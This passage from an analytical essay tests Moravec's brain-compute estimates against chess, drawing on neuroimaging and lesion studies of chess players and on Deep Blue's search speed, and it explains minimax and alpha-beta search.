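Hänggi and colleagues measured the caudate at about 4.1 cubic centimetres on each side in chess players, so the budget for the pair would be about 550,000 MIPS, and less for the head alone. But this can't be the whole budget for a serious game, because players with two minutes for a move have time for the longer kind of thought that engaged the professionals' cortex. A player may therefore use different tissue in fast and slow games, so the time per move would affect the task share as well as the quality of play.

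Newer work has added many regions and connections. Williams, Palace and colleagues reviewed 18 studies from the previous decade in *Neural correlates of chess expertise* (2025). Thirteen of the studies compared experienced players with novices. They report that experts show more activity in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and in the posterior middle temporal gyrus, on its side. Samples were often small, and in many studies nobody played chess in the scanner. Some researchers scanned players at rest or measured only brain structure.

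Researchers have also recorded brain activity during real games, but with methods that reveal little about how much tissue is active. In one study from the review, 20 club players and 20 novices played three-minute online games while sensors shone infrared light through their skulls, which reaches only the outer part of the brain. Another team recorded 14 players with electrodes on the scalp, which track the timing of brain activity well but locate it poorly. These studies don't measure the volume of tissue that a strong player uses while choosing moves in a real game, which a chess budget needs.

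### Why activation maps do not measure computation

Even a perfect brain scan taken during a real game would not directly give a compute budget. The coloured patches on an activation map mark places where activity differed between two conditions. Subtracting one condition from the other removes any computation that both require, however large.

Bartlett and colleagues (2013), in *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They scanned experts and weaker players as they looked at normal and random chess positions. In the experts, subtracting the random positions from the normal ones left only the insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain. Reversing the subtraction showed extensive activity in the frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital lobes. The same scans could therefore lead someone to conclude that chess needs very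 little brain tissue or a great deal, depending on which subtraction they used.

The size of a patch also depends on a statistical threshold. Researchers colour a voxel only if the difference there is large compared with its variation from player to player. For a comparison of two conditions in one group of players, the usual measure is

t = average difference ÷ (spread between players ÷ √number of players).

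Suppose the average difference in some voxel is half as large as the spread. Then t is 1.4 with 8 players and 5 with 100. If the researchers colour every voxel with a t above 4, they will colour this one only in the larger study, even though the players' brains are no different. The coloured volume therefore tends to grow with the number of people scanned.

Bilalić and colleagues ran into the threshold problem in their experiment with the three-by-three board. They looked for regions where the difference in activity between recognizing chess pieces and recognizing geometrical shapes was larger in experts than in novices. No region passed their usual threshold, but an area on the right side of the brain did when they lowered it slightly.

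Their 2010 volumes have a similar weakness. To reduce noise, they blurred the images with a filter 8 millimetres wide, which is standard practice. A cube that wide has a volume of 512 cubic millimetres, but the smaller of their two pattern-recognition areas measured only 162. The scan can therefore show roughly where that area is, but its measured size mostly reflects where the researchers set the threshold.

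Blood flow adds another error because it rises over a larger volume than the active tissue. Counting only the voxels that become more active also leaves out regions whose activity falls. Duan and colleagues (2012), in *Large-Scale Brain Networks in Board Game Experts*, gave Chinese chess problems to masters and novices. The masters suppressed the default mode network, a group of regions that is usually most active when people have no particular task, more than the novices did. It is hard to say whether a player "uses" a region by suppressing it.

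### How little a task changes the brain's energy use

The brain is never idle, so a map of differences shows small changes on top of a high level of background activity. The neurologist Marcus Raichle, in *The Brain's Dark Energy* (2006), estimated that momentary demands from the outside world may add as little as 0.5 to 1% to the brain's energy use. Applying that percentage to Moravec's 100 million MIPS would give a task 0.5 to 1 million MIPS. But this figure would leave out the background activity that the subtraction removes, some of which may be just as necessary for finding a move.

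Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated how much activity the cortex can afford. Every time a neuron fires, it has to spend energy restoring its electrical charge, in the form of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. AI Impacts sets out the calculation. The cortex has about 3.9 × 10^20 molecules of ATP available per minute for this work, each firing takes about 2.2 × 10^9, and there are about 1.9 × 10^10 cortical neurons:

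3.9 × 10^20 ÷ 60 ÷ (2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 firings per neuron per second.

An average cortical neuron can therefore fire only about once every six seconds. Neurons that take part in a task fire much faster than that, so most of the others have to stay quiet. Lennie concluded that around 1% of cortical neurons can be active at once (National Geographic, *10% Myth, 1% Fact?*). He built on Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), which had put the limit at 15% or less for rodents.

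Lennie's 1% is the fraction of neurons active at once, which does not measure how much of the brain a task uses. The active neurons change from moment to moment, and an average neuron would fire about 19 times during a two-minute move. The 1% therefore does not show that a task uses only 15 cubic centimetres of brain, or a million MIPS. Moravec's figure is also for whole blocks of tissue, including any quiet neurons, so there is no reason to multiply it by the active fraction.

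Activity is also a poor guide to computation because many neurons may be doing the same thing. Dividing 19 billion neurons by 528 cubic centimetres of grey matter gives about 36 million per cubic centimetre, or nearly a million in each of the voxels that Bilalić and colleagues used. A scanner records one number for each voxel, so it can't distinguish neurons that are doing different things from neurons that are repeating one another to overcome noise. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Wärnberg and Kumar suggesting that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons may vary in only about ten independent ways. If that is typical, a region can be very active and still do much less computing than its number of neurons suggests.

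### Tissue that differs in trained players

Structural scans avoid some of these problems because they measure anatomy and require no control task. Hänggi and colleagues compared 20 male chess players, three of them grandmasters, with 20 men of similar age and education who were not chess experts. The players had an average rating of 2366 and had been playing for about 20 years. If chess had built up a large dedicated region, one would expect to see it in this comparison.

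The researchers found no region with more grey matter in the chess players. The players had less in one cluster of 44 voxels on the left side of the brain, near the areas that Bilalić and colleagues had linked to recognizing pieces. If those voxels were 2 millimetres wide, as is usual with the researchers' software, the cluster filled 0.35 cubic centimetres. This difference was significant at the usual 5% level when the researchers searched only regions that earlier work had connected with chess, but not when they searched the whole brain. The total volume of grey matter did not differ significantly between the groups.

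Other researchers have also mostly found less tissue in adult experts. In *Cortical thickness and functional connectivity changes in Chinese chess experts*, Ouellette and colleagues (2020) compared 29 experts with 29 novices and found ten regions where the experts' cortex was thinner and none where it was thicker. Thickness in these regions was not related to the experts' ratings or hours of practice. Duan and colleagues had reported that experts have smaller caudates. Hänggi and colleagues found no such difference between their groups, but players with more years of experience had smaller caudates. Experience and age were hard to separate, although caudate volume fell with age more clearly in the players than in the other men.

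Children may be different. *A Brain Imaging Study on the Association Between Chess Expertise and Visual Spatial Working Memory in School-Aged Children* (2026) reports that stronger young players have more grey matter in some regions. In adults, *Comprehensive Investigation of White Matter Tracts in Professional Chess Players* also describes differences in white matter, which contains the fibres connecting brain regions. Several of the professionals' long-distance pathways showed signs of better-organized fibres, and some of these signs were stronger in players who had trained for longer.

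To explain the smaller volumes, Duan and colleagues favour the idea that practice removes redundant connections and leaves a more efficient circuit. Hänggi and colleagues leave open whether chess changes the brain or people with such brains take up chess. Either way, these findings fit badly with a budget proportional to volume. If the caudate shrinks as a player gains experience, its tissue budget falls while the player may be getting better. The volume that has changed also doesn't measure how much tissue is used for chess, because people can learn by adjusting the strength of existing connections, which might leave a region's size unchanged.

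### Tissue that a player could not do without

Brain damage offers a more direct test of what a task needs. Carlsmith discusses such evidence under the question "Do we need the whole brain?" and answers no for some tasks. Some of the few people born without a cerebellum reportedly have normal or nearly normal intelligence, but others have severe cognitive impairments, and researchers dispute the claim that some have no symptoms. Surgeons have also removed or disconnected one cerebral hemisphere in some patients to stop severe epileptic seizures. In a 2004 study of 71 such patients by Pulsifer and colleagues, IQ changed by less than 15 points between surgery and follow-up in 34 of the 53 for whom Carlsmith gives a figure.

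If half a brain were enough to play chess well, the task share could be no more than about 50%, or 50 million MIPS. The surgical cases don't quite establish even that limit, because they report IQ rather than chess skill. A small change in IQ may mean only that a patient's score was low both before and after surgery. The diseased half may also have been doing little before surgery because the other half had already taken over its work. Better evidence would be a player's chess rating before and after losing a known piece of brain tissue.

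Such evidence could still make the share of the brain used for chess look too small. Losing a small region can ruin a skill that also depends on many others, so counting only the lost tissue would leave out the rest. A player might also recover after losing a region that normally contributes a lot to their play, because other tissue can learn to replace it. The recovery would then wrongly suggest that the lost region had contributed nothing.

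Carlsmith did not think that missing brain tissue justified a large cut in his estimate for the whole brain, and he doubted that the cut would reach a factor of ten. He expected at least some tasks to require most of the brain, and thought it would be surprising if evolution had kept large parts that use a lot of energy but do nothing. His argument applies to a machine that has to do everything a brain can do, so it doesn't limit the cut for chess. If chess uses 3% of the brain, the budget would fall by a factor of about 30.

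### Tissue that chess shares with other tasks

Much of the tissue that responds to chess also does other things. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds so strongly to faces that some researchers think it is specialized for them. Bownds (2011) describes three experiments in which it was more active in chess experts than in novices, but only when they looked at realistic positions on a full board. *A functional MRI study of high-level cognition. II. The game of GO (2003)* describes activity in the frontal, parietal and occipital lobes of people playing Go, the same lobes that Atherton and colleagues found active for chess.

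Counting only brain tissue used exclusively for chess might give a task share of zero. None of these studies identifies such tissue, which is unsurprising because chess is far too recent for evolution to have produced a region for it. The budget would then be zero MIPS, which is plainly wrong. Dividing shared tissue according to how often a person uses it for chess is no better, because a chess program needs its full computing power during every game, however rarely it plays.

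For a machine that only plays chess, it makes more sense to count shared tissue in full, because the machine has no face-recognition system to reuse. But this will overstate what the machine needs, since a region that recognizes thousands of faces can do a great deal that chess never requires. A full count can therefore support only a claim that the budget is enough, not that the machine needs all of it.

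A human player has to find the pieces by looking, while a chess program receives their positions as data. A budget for the program should therefore leave out the eyes and the parts of the visual cortex that turn light into a picture of a board. It should still include some visual areas, because there is no clear anatomical boundary between seeing the board and understanding the position. Atherton and colleagues found extra activity in the occipital lobes even after matching the pictures in their two tasks, and the experts studied by Bilalić and colleagues seem to do part of their chess thinking in regions that normally recognize objects and scenes.

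### Volume, mass and number of neurons

The share of the brain a task uses depends on whether it is measured by mass or by number of neurons, even if the task doesn't involve the cerebellum. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but only 10% of its mass, while the cerebral cortex and the white matter beneath it weigh about 1,233 grams, or 82% of the brain. A task that used the whole cortex and none of the cerebellum would therefore use about 82% of the brain by mass but at most 20% by number of neurons.

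Chess is probably closer to that case than to a task like juggling, since most of the regions in the imaging studies are in the cortex. Suppose a player uses 50 cubic centimetres of the brain outside the cerebellum. That is 3.3% of the brain's volume, so dividing Moravec's 100 million MIPS evenly by volume gives it 3.3 million MIPS. But the same tissue has only about 0.7% of the brain's neurons, so dividing them evenly by neuron gives it about 740,000 MIPS.

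Volume seems a better measure than neuron count. About 50 billion of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny granule cells, each with comparatively few synapses, and Carlsmith notes that the cerebellum uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. It would be odd to assign it 80% of the brain's computing power just because its cells are small. Still, two reasonable measures differ by a factor of four or five, so any estimate of the share of the brain a task uses is rough.

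A smaller problem is that Moravec divided his total by the volume of the whole brain, including white matter, while activation maps mainly show grey matter. In the players whom Hänggi and colleagues measured, the cortex had about 528 cubic centimetres of grey matter and 546 of white matter, or roughly equal amounts. Using Moravec's figure consistently therefore means roughly doubling any volume taken from an activation map.

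### The range for chess

The table compares the brain volumes implied by the different meanings of "uses". The shares are percentages of Moravec's 1,500 cubic centimetres for the whole brain, and the budgets multiply each volume by his 67,000 MIPS per cubic centimetre. The first three rows give the volumes as measured, without doubling them to account for white matter.

| Meaning of "uses" | Tissue | Volume (cubic centimetres) | Task share | Budget (MIPS) |
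|---|---|---|---|---|
| More active in experts | Two pattern-recognition areas | 0.6 | 0.04% | 40,000 |
| More active in fast play | Both caudate nuclei, counted whole | 8.3 | 0.6% | 550,000 |
| Different in trained players | One cluster with less grey matter | 0.35 | 0.02% | 23,000 |
| Needed for good play | Half the brain, as a tentative upper limit | 750 | 50% | 50 million |
| Used for nothing but chess | None identified | 0 | 0% | 0 |

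None of these rows gives the volume that a strong player uses to choose moves in a serious game. For that, one has to combine the evidence and guess. Three round numbers are useful for comparison:

- 1 cubic centimetre gives about 67,000 MIPS.
- 50 cubic centimetres give about 3.3 million MIPS.
- 300 cubic centimetres give 20 million MIPS.

One cubic centimetre is a reasonable size for a single component, such as the areas that recognize familiar arrangements of pieces, but too small for the whole task. The caudate alone is several times as large, and a player who thinks for two minutes also uses the frontal and parietal cortex.

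Fifty cubic centimetres is one-thirtieth of the brain, the fraction Moravec used when he compared Kasparov with Deep Blue. About 25 cubic centimetres of that would be grey matter, or 5% of the cortex, with the rest being white matter. This would be enough for a modest patch in each of the regions that imaging studies repeatedly identify. The figure is a plausible guess, but the scans give no reason to prefer it to 20 or 100 cubic centimetres.

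Three hundred cubic centimetres corresponds to about 150 cubic centimetres of grey matter, or 28% of the cortex. One might reach this figure by counting large parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes in full because chess uses them for memory, attention and planning. It is probably more than chess needs, but activation maps can't rule it out because they miss tissue that is equally active in both conditions being compared.

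A range of 10 to 300 cubic centimetres, or 0.7% to 20% of the brain, seems fair. At 67,000 MIPS per cubic centimetre, the chess budget is then between 670,000 and 20 million MIPS. Using the retina's measured size lowers the figure to about 5,700 MIPS per cubic centimetre and the budget to between 57,000 and 1.7 million MIPS. If both the volume and the figure per cubic centimetre are uncertain, the budget could be anywhere from 57,000 to 20 million MIPS, a factor of about 350.

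## Moravec's check against Deep Blue

Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, which falls inside the range of 57,000 to 20 million MIPS for the tissue a chess player uses. The agreement means little, because the range would also have included a machine fifty times slower. Moravec himself compared the machine with Kasparov's whole brain, without estimating how much of it Kasparov used for chess, and argued that the result supported his figure of 100 million MIPS.

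### Why machines reached chess early

The argument depends on Moravec's view, held for at least ten years, that people are not very good at chess. In *Mind Children* he called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Seeing and moving are thousands of times older. Moravec (1991) gives chess as an example of this new trick in *The Universal Robot*. He thought that the parts of the brain that do such reasoning are poorly organized, and that people had not noticed because until recently they had no competition. By then Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

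In 1998 Moravec compared improving computers to water rising over his landscape of human abilities. He wrote that the water had begun to cover the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memorization fifty years earlier, and that "now the flood has reached the foothills" of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

In 2000 Moravec compared mental calculation to "little ripples on the surface of a deep, turbulent pool". A clerk adding up figures has to ignore the noise down the hall, the feel of the chair and any family worries, so most of the work is suppressing other brain activity, which a mechanical calculator doesn't have to do. Moravec thought chess uses more of the brain than arithmetic does, because the mental steps behind a good move are complex and hidden from the player. On this view a machine should be able to win at chess with much less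 computing power than a whole brain has, but it provides no estimate of how much less.

### Converting Deep Blue's speed into MIPS

Most of Deep Blue's work took place on chips that could do nothing except play chess, so its speed in ordinary instructions has to be inferred. Moravec multiplied the number of positions it examined by the number of instructions that chess programs on general-purpose computers use for each position:

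200 million positions per second × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS.

That is roughly one-thirtieth of 100 million MIPS.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, estimates in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position, compared with Moravec's 16,000. At 200 million positions per second, this makes Deep Blue equivalent to 8 million MIPS, or about one-twelfth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Hsu's conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, rate one chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions per second when it examines 2.5 million positions per second. That is 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position, a range that includes Moravec's figure.

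Moravec counted 256 chips in the 1997 machine and Hsu counted 480. The difference affects estimates of the machine's peak speed, but not Moravec's result, because he started from the speed of the whole machine. If all 480 chips had worked without interruption, they could have examined about a billion positions per second, which Hsu converts to 40 million MIPS. Deep Blue sustained only about a fifth of that. The sustained speed is the right one for this comparison because it reflects the positions the machine actually examined while choosing its moves against Kasparov.

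Hsu's article also provides the data for a much lower estimate. In early 1997, a hardware fault and a reduced clock speed limited one test chip to 7 to 14% of its normal speed, or about 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. According to Hsu, this was about as fast as the fastest commercial chess program on a personal computer with a 180-megahertz Pentium Pro processor. If that processor completed one instruction per clock cycle, the program used only about 500 to 1,300 instructions per position. At that rate, a general-purpose computer would need 100,000 to 260,000 MIPS to examine 200 million positions per second. The Pentium Pro could complete up to three instructions per cycle, so the true figure may be as much as three times higher, but it would still be well below Moravec's.

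| Basis for the conversion | Instructions per position | Positions per second | MIPS | Fraction of 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's average for chess programs | 16,000 | 200 million | 3.2 million | 1/31 |
| Hsu's slides, low end | 10,000 | 200 million | 2 million | 1/50 |
| Hsu's upper figure, sustained speed | 40,000 | 200 million | 8 million | 1/12 |
| Hsu's upper figure, peak speed | 40,000 | 1 billion | 40 million | 1/2.5 |
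| Commercial program, one instruction per tick | 500 to 1,300 | 200 million | 100,000 to 260,000 | 1/1,000 to 1/400 |

The machine described in the last row would have played worse than Deep Blue. Deep Blue's chips scored each position with an evaluation function that covered king safety, pawn structure, trapped pieces and much else, and Hsu thought it was probably more complicated than any that researchers had described in print. The single slowed-down chip won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs. It searched at about the speed of a good commercial program, so its advantage must have come largely from how it evaluated each position.

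The higher rows may overstate what a general-purpose computer would need, for a different reason. Hsu chose some of the chip's methods because they were efficient in hardware. To find one move, for example, the chip worked out all the possible moves at once, which took no extra time but would be wasteful in software. A programmer who wanted equally good moves would look for a method that used fewer instructions. Moravec intended his ratings, including those of the chess machines in his chart *AI's Sudden Boil*, to be minimums, but neither 16,000 nor 40,000 instructions per position is known to be the minimum.

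### One-thirtieth as a product of two unknowns

Kasparov lost the 1997 match to Deep Blue by 2.5 points to 3.5, so the two were close in strength. Hsu calculates that Deep Blue performed at a rating of about 2875 against Kasparov's 2815, but warns that six games are too few for the number to be taken seriously. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" at one-thirtieth efficiency. If so, a machine with one-thirtieth of the brain's computing power should play about as well as Kasparov, as Deep Blue did. In the caption *Agony to ecstasy* in his book *Robot* (1998), Moravec puts the efficiency at 3% and adds that "hardly anyone else" could match it.

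Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec obtained the figure of one-thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS by his estimate for the brain. If he had estimated the brain at a billion MIPS, the same division would have given one three-hundredth, and he could have asked whether that was plausible instead. Deep Blue therefore supports his brain estimate only to the extent that there was independent reason to expect an efficiency near one-thirtieth.

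Finding such a reason is hard because the efficiency combines two quantities:

program budget ÷ whole-brain estimate = task share × (program budget ÷ tissue budget).

The ratio in brackets compares the computing power Deep Blue needed with the retina-based estimate for the brain tissue Kasparov used. If Kasparov used 0.1% of his brain, Deep Blue needed about 33 times the estimate for that tissue. If he used 20%, it needed only one-sixth. The two are equal only if he used one-thirtieth of his brain, or 50 cubic centimetres. Brain scans are consistent with a share of roughly 0.7 to 20%, and the result of the match doesn't narrow that range.

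One can also turn the calculation round and ask what Deep Blue implies about the brain:

whole-brain estimate = program budget ÷ efficiency.

Suppose the task share is between 0.7% and 20%, and a good chess program needs between a tenth of the tissue budget and ten times that budget. The range for the chess program is a guess, but not an extreme one. The efficiency could then be anywhere from 0.07% to 200%, and the brain's computing power anywhere from 1.6 million to 4.6 billion MIPS. Moravec's figure for the brain lies in this last range, but so would a figure ten times higher or lower.

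The implied efficiency also varies greatly with the player. Hsu's slides suggest that a single chip played at the level of a strong grandmaster. At 2.5 million positions per second and 16,000 instructions per position, one chip performed the equivalent of 40,000 MIPS, or 1/2,500 of Moravec's figure for the brain. By the same reasoning, a strong grandmaster uses his brain for chess about eighty times less efficiently than Kasparov did. But a player rated 200 points below Kasparov should still score about one point in every four games against him. Two people so close in skill, with brains of similar size, are unlikely to differ eightyfold in how efficiently they use them. More likely, a search program needs a very large increase in speed to gain a modest amount of strength near the top. In that case, the fraction one-thirtieth depends heavily on how search programs improve with speed, which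 has nothing to do with Kasparov's brain.

### Results that would have counted against the estimate

If a machine of only 1,000 MIPS had beaten Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov's efficiency would have come out at one part in 100,000. Moravec could have replied that chess is easier for machines than he had thought, and nothing in his account of human abilities would have ruled this out.

Moravec had already accepted a much lower estimate of how efficiently people use their brains for chess. In *The Universal Robot*, which still used his older figure of 10 million MIPS for the brain, he judged that average computers and people were "about the same" at chess and theorem proving. By his later account, an inexpensive personal computer of the time ran at about 1 MIPS, which implies an efficiency of about one ten-millionth. He was presumably thinking of ordinary players, who use their brains for chess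 less efficiently than Kasparov. Still, he took this as evidence that people are bad at chess, not that his figure for the brain was too high.

Human arithmetic is a more extreme case. With Moravec's limit of a millionth of a MIPS for a person's calculating ability, the efficiency is less than

10^-6 MIPS ÷ 10^8 MIPS = 10^-14.

Moravec gives the example of William Shanks, who spent several years working out 707 digits of pi by hand and published them in 1873. Every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a program ran for a few months on a new computer and produced more than a billion digits. Shanks's performance doesn't show that his brain had less than a millionth of a MIPS. If a person's efficiency at a mental task can be as low as 10^-14, a program that does the task well with little computing power is no evidence that the brain estimate is too high.

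A program that needed much more computing power would have been a bigger problem for Moravec's estimate. If Deep Blue had needed a billion MIPS to match Kasparov, ten times Moravec's figure for the entire brain, he would have had to conclude either that the figure was too low or that Deep Blue was inefficient.

Using the retina's measured size reduces Moravec's estimate for the brain to about 8.6 million MIPS. Deep Blue then had 37% of the brain's computing power by Moravec's conversion, and 93% by Hsu's upper figure. Both are well above 20%, a generous estimate of the share of the brain used for chess. So either 8.6 million MIPS is too low or Deep Blue used more computing power than the brain tissue a human player uses for chess. Moravec's older figure of 10 million MIPS has much the same problem.

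### Deep Blue as a lower limit

This suggests the best defence of Moravec's check, which is that it can expose a brain estimate that is far too low. If nobody can use their brain with an efficiency above one, then Kasparov's brain must have had at least as much computing power as Deep Blue, or about 3 million MIPS. That would exclude the estimate of 1 million MIPS from counting all the retina's neurons, including its light detectors. Hsu's upper figure of 8 million MIPS would also exclude the estimate of 4 million MIPS based on energy use. This defence also works without knowing the task share.

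Moravec rates a brain by the smallest computer that could mimic it, which gives the defence some logical support. A computer that mimicked Kasparov would have to play chess as well as Kasparov in the same time. The rating of Kasparov's brain therefore cannot be lower than the speed of the slowest computer that could do that.

This reasoning is sound, but it depends on knowing the least computing power any program would need to play at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue shows only that 3 million MIPS is enough. If a better program could play as well with a thousandth of that power, the lower limit on the brain would also fall to a thousandth. Something close to this has happened. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the program Shredder 9 above human level by 2005 on a personal computer with a 1,200-megahertz processor, which runs at a few thousand MIPS at most. All the estimates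 for the whole brain are far higher, so the limit no longer excludes any of them.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reviewed a book on computer chess in *Science* a month after the 1997 match. His review, *AI as Sport* (McCarthy 1997), said that computer play at Deep Blue's level took "many millions of times as much computing" as a human player does, and that a program could reach champion level with enormously less. If Deep Blue was equivalent to 3 million MIPS, the human player would be using about 1 MIPS or less. The efficiency, in Moravec's sense, could then be far above one for the part of the brain involved.

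McCarthy's "many millions" is best read as a judgement, because he didn't say how he had measured a human player's computing. His examples of waste are more persuasive. Chess programs of the time used most of their computation to reject the same moves millions of times each. They also treated the board as a whole, while people divide it into regions, think about each one and then consider how the regions interact. McCarthy imagined a board 8 squares by 32, on which people would play almost as well as usual but the programs would be unable to search deeply.

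The chess programmer Anthony Cozzie took the opposite view in a forum discussion quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a human player compares the board with several hundred thousand remembered positions, allowing for inexact matches, and that this takes far more computation than a conventional search. If that is right, Deep Blue used less computing power than Kasparov, and the defence is correct about Kasparov, although it can't prove this.

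Like McCarthy, Cozzie did not measure the player's computation, and the two may have been counting different things. McCarthy seems to have meant the moves a player considers, and Cozzie the recognition that brings those moves to mind. A retina-based estimate covers all the work a piece of tissue does, so Cozzie's way of counting is closer to Moravec's. But a program can find the same move without recognizing positions as a person does, so the computation a person uses for recognition doesn't set a minimum for the program.

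### Hanson's objection and Moravec's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, in the same peer commentary as Sandberg, questioned whether chess was a fair example. Moravec had argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster computers, citing chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought computing power limited progress there. They chose problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge that someone would have to encode. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to bring success on those problems.

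Looking only at tasks where speed was the main obstacle creates a selection effect that makes computing power seem to explain success at tasks in general. Deep Blue's victory is therefore weak evidence of how much computing power other tasks need, however well its 3 million MIPS fits Moravec's estimate.

Moravec answered that McCarthy and other pioneers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He believed that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson pointed out that this reply added knowledge as a second requirement, and asked whether Moravec accepted that acquiring it might not speed up at the same rate as hardware.

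Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers 100 trillion operations per second, but he still thought computing power was the main limit on progress under the conditions of 1998. A few days later he offered a simple model in which the cost of computing halves every year and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. With a thousand researchers on ordinary workstations, the hardware is ready in year 20. If their employers dismiss all but ten and spend the savings on supercomputers, it is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model still needed to specify how many trials were necessary and how their number depended on the researchers and their machines.

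McCarthy had made a similar objection more than twenty years earlier. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas then available would be enough for human-level intelligence, even with a billion times as much processing power. He thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if programmed well enough, but allowed that the shortest route might include the millionfold increase in power that Moravec wanted.

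Deep Blue's strength depended on chess knowledge as well as speed. It was level with Kasparov after four games of the 1996 match, but he then found its weaknesses and won the last two games easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough, and designed the 1997 chip to hold as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. Between games of the 1997 match, the team also changed how much weight the machine gave to different features of a position. Moravec's conversion does not account for chess knowledge, so it would have given the same 3 million MIPS to a machine that examined positions just as quickly but judged them badly.

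## Searching for a move and imitating a brain region

Deep Blue and Kasparov played at about the same strength in 1997, but they chose moves differently. Deep Blue examined billions of positions for each move, with little computation on each position, while a human player can examine perhaps a few dozen. Whether an estimate based on neural tissue can predict the computing power a chess program needs depends on how similar the program's method must be to a human player's.

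### Search on a small tree

Chess programs still follow a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Suppose a program playing White has three legal moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions in pawns from White's point of view, so +1 means White is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
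|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +3, +2 | +1 |
| B | 0, +5, +4 | 0 |
| C | −2, +4, +3 | −2 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each move is worth the lowest score in its row. White plays A, which guarantees at least +1. Programmers call this rule minimax, because the program takes the minimum on the opponent's turns and the maximum on its own. In a deeper tree, it applies the rule level by level, working back from the final positions to the present one.

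A computer that could follow every line of play to the end of the game would need only three scores, for a win, a draw and a loss. Shannon saw that chess has too many lines for this. Even if only four moves were worth considering at each turn, a game of 38 moves a side would have 4^76, or about 6 × 10^45, different lines. The program therefore has to stop searching before the game ends and estimate who is ahead.

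Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with less work. Examining A shows that White can get +1. Black's first reply to B brings White down to 0, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies lead to, and the program skips them. It drops C after one reply for the same reason, having scored five positions instead of nine. The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with C, then B, and had always examined Black's weakest replies first, it would have scored all nine.

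With b legal moves at every turn and an even depth of d plies (a ply is a move by one side), the numbers of final positions are:

minimax: b^d

alpha-beta with the best ordering: 2 × b^(d/2) − 1.

For the small tree, these give 9 and 5. With 32 legal moves and a depth of four plies, they give about a million and about 2,000. This fits Hsu's account of Deep Blue, in which the number of positions grew about a thousandfold with every four plies.

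A program can still badly misjudge a move if it stops searching in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Suppose Black's first reply to B is to take a knight with the queen, and White can safely take the queen in return. The score of 0 counts the lost knight but not the queen that White is about to win. Quiescence search continues past the normal limit through captures, and sometimes checks, until one side has no captures left or prefers to leave the position as it is. Here it changes the score from 0 to +9, so Black would choose the reply that leads to +4. B is now worth +4, so the program plays B rather than A.

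According to Hsu, quiescence search, a rule about when to stop searching, usually makes a program examine two to four times as many positions. In an early measurement, it improved play as much as searching four plies deeper, which can multiply the number of positions by a thousand. The rule therefore gave the same improvement with up to 250 to 500 times fewer positions. A programmer's good idea can reduce the program budget that much, while the player's brain, and so the tissue budget, stays the same.

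### Deep Blue's search

Hsu says Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, about what a machine running at 200 million positions per second would examine in three minutes. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that during the match itself the machine averaged only 126 million positions per second in searches longer than a minute, or about 23 billion in three minutes. At that speed, Moravec's conversion would give 2 million MIPS instead of 3 million.

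In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine every line to an average depth of about 12 plies. In a 12-ply search, one of its 30 general-purpose processors searched the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chess chips searched the last four and the captures beyond them. The general-purpose processors covered two-thirds of the depth but less than 1% of the positions.

Most of the positions were ones no strong player would consider. In a 12-ply search that tries every move, one side is ahead by more than a pawn in 60 to 90% of positions, because the search includes terrible moves by both players. Deep Blue's chips saved time by giving each final position a quick score first and running the slower, full evaluation only if the quick score was inconclusive. Hsu's 40,000 instructions per position is therefore an upper estimate.

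Deep Blue searched some lines more deeply than others. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to Michael Valvo, an international master, who had clearly searched much deeper than the machine. Campbell and colleagues concluded that strong players can calculate further ahead than a machine that searches all lines to the same depth, even at the highest conceivable speed. They made Deep Blue follow forcing lines, in which one side has few reasonable replies, to about 40 plies.

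### How strong players choose a move

In a study first published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. World-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker players or look much further ahead, and even grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations before deciding. The best players differed mainly in how quickly they turned their attention to good moves.

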